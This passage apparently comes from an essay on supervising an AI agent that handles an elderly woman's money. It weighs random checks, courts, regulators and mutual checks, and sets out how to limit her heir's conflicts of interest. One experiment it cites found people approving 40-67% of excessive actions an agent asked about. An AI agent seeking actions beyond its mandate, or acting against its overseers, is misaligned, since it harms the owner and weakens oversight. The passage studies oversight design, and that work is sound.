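Requiring both overseers to consent makes sense for an annuity that Ruth cannot cancel. The Bermuda rule would protect her less than a single overseer would. But the 9% figure is too optimistic if both overseers read the same misleading notice, or if both are AI systems with similar blind spots. One overseer should start from the agent's notice and the other from the seller's contract and the bank's records. A second half-hour review costs $50, which is easy to justify for a $60,000 purchase but not for a washing machine.

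### Who watches the overseer?

The law professor Gregory Alexander (2006) asked in the title of an article on trust protectors who would watch the watchmen. If Ruth hires a second overseer to watch the first, the second also needs watching, and each additional overseer would use up more of her savings.

However, the amounts at stake shrink quickly with each added layer of oversight. The risk of abuse by the overseer was estimated earlier at $80 a year, so someone who watched only for abuse could save Ruth at most that much. A second professional at $150 a year would not be worth it, but a random check at $3 a year would be if it prevented about 4% of the abuse. Someone who watched the checkers would protect even less money. Ruth therefore needs only a cheap check on the overseer and someone with final authority.

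While Ruth is well, she should normally have this role, since she can dismiss the overseer at any time. But she may not notice a problem. In the experiment on permission rules, Yan found that people approved between 40% and 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked them about, depending on how the system worked. Ruth might approve a captured overseer's annual report just as readily. A one-page summary from the outside checker would help her more, including how many decisions the checker examined and how many the professional had not read properly.

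A court can order people to produce records and can remove an overseer against their will, which matters once Ruth cannot decide for herself. But it acts only when somebody brings a case. CYK's *Protectors of a trust* notes that a beneficiary's disagreement with a protector is unlikely to be enough to justify removal. The court is more likely to act if keeping the protector would harm the beneficiaries or the running of the trust. The harm from a few overpriced insurance policies might not meet that standard, and the legal fees could exceed the price of the policies.

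A regulator could inspect overseers at random and compare the records of thousands of clients to detect favouritism that no single client would notice. This would help people with small savings most, because they cannot afford a lawsuit. But overseers of AI agents are not yet a profession and have no regulator, and having one would not guarantee their independence. Before the trial in Gujarat, the regulator there considered the audits too unreliable to use and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

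The parties could also watch one another. Mondaq's *When Must a Trustee Apply to Remove a Protector* describes a case where trustees blocked a badly conflicted protector's attempts to get hold of the trust property, then went to court to have him removed. The court approved and suggested that the trustees had a duty to seek his removal. The article objects that a protector is there to monitor the trustee, and that such a duty might require too much courage from trustees.

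A person might be afraid to report a professional overseer, but Ruth's agent could alert her automatically if, for instance, the overseer kept refusing proposals until they involved a particular insurer. But the provider could also use such alerts to get rid of a strict overseer. The agent should therefore send Ruth a list of the refusals and the reasons for them without recommending dismissal, and it should have no power to suspend the overseer.

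Mutual checks are thus better for finding problems than for resolving them. Ruth can resolve them while she is well. Once she is ill, a court can do so, using the outside checker's findings as evidence, but somebody must be able to take those findings to court. The checker should therefore send them to both Ana and Ruth's attorney or, if Ana is the attorney, to Ana and someone who will not inherit.

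### Applying the rules to Ana

Ana passes the test on payment, since she is unpaid and has no connection with the provider. But she stands to inherit from her mother, Ruth, which gives her a conflict of interest. Ruth could remove the conflict by leaving everything to charity, but that would be drastic. It is easier to leave the inheritance in place and limit what Ana can decide, because their interests clash only in some cases.

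| Decision | How Ana's interest compares with Ruth's | Ana's role |
|---|---|---|
| Fake $12,000 roofing invoice | The same: both lose if the agent pays | Raises the alarm |
| Genuine roof repair | Mostly the same, though Ana may favour a costlier repair to a house she will inherit | Gives facts about the house |
| $15,000 trip with a friend | Opposed: Ana keeps what Ruth does not spend | May object, but does not decide |
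| $60,000 annuity | Opposed: the income ends when Ruth dies | Answers factual questions from the professional |

If Ana is concerned about a payment to a stranger, it is safer for her to send an alert that makes the professional review it again than to veto it herself. She knows more than the professional about such payments and has little to gain from wrongly refusing one, but a veto could block a gift that Ruth wants to make. Ana should not be able to amend the mandate or have any say in the professional's fee or reappointment.

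Ana might also influence the professional without meaning to. When Ruth dies, Ana, as her heir, will need help with the estate, and the professional will already know Ruth's affairs. A professional who hoped for that work might hesitate to approve a $15,000 trip over Ana's objection. Ruth's contract could bar the professional from working for Ana or the estate until two years after Ruth's death. Ana would lose a convenient adviser, but the ban would remove a conflict of interest that nobody would otherwise think to disclose.

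The choice of overseer can cause trouble in a family. IFC Review's *Disappointed Protectors* describes a Jersey case in which a father used his powers under several trusts to choose new trustees and to name his two sons as protectors while they were in a long-running dispute with their sister. The court overturned his choices as irrational and a breach of his duties, partly because he had ignored the new trustee's lack of experience and money.

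Ruth owes nobody a similar duty when she decides who may see her own bank statements, so a court would have less reason to interfere. But if Ruth also had a son who was not speaking to Ana, sending the alerts only to Ana would let Ana watch their mother's gifts to him. Ruth could leave gifts to family members out of Ana's alerts and have the professional review them instead.

The professional could also review Ana's objections and their outcomes once a year. If Ana had questioned eight of her mother's last ten holidays and gifts but none of the expensive repairs to the house, someone other than Ana should tell Ruth.
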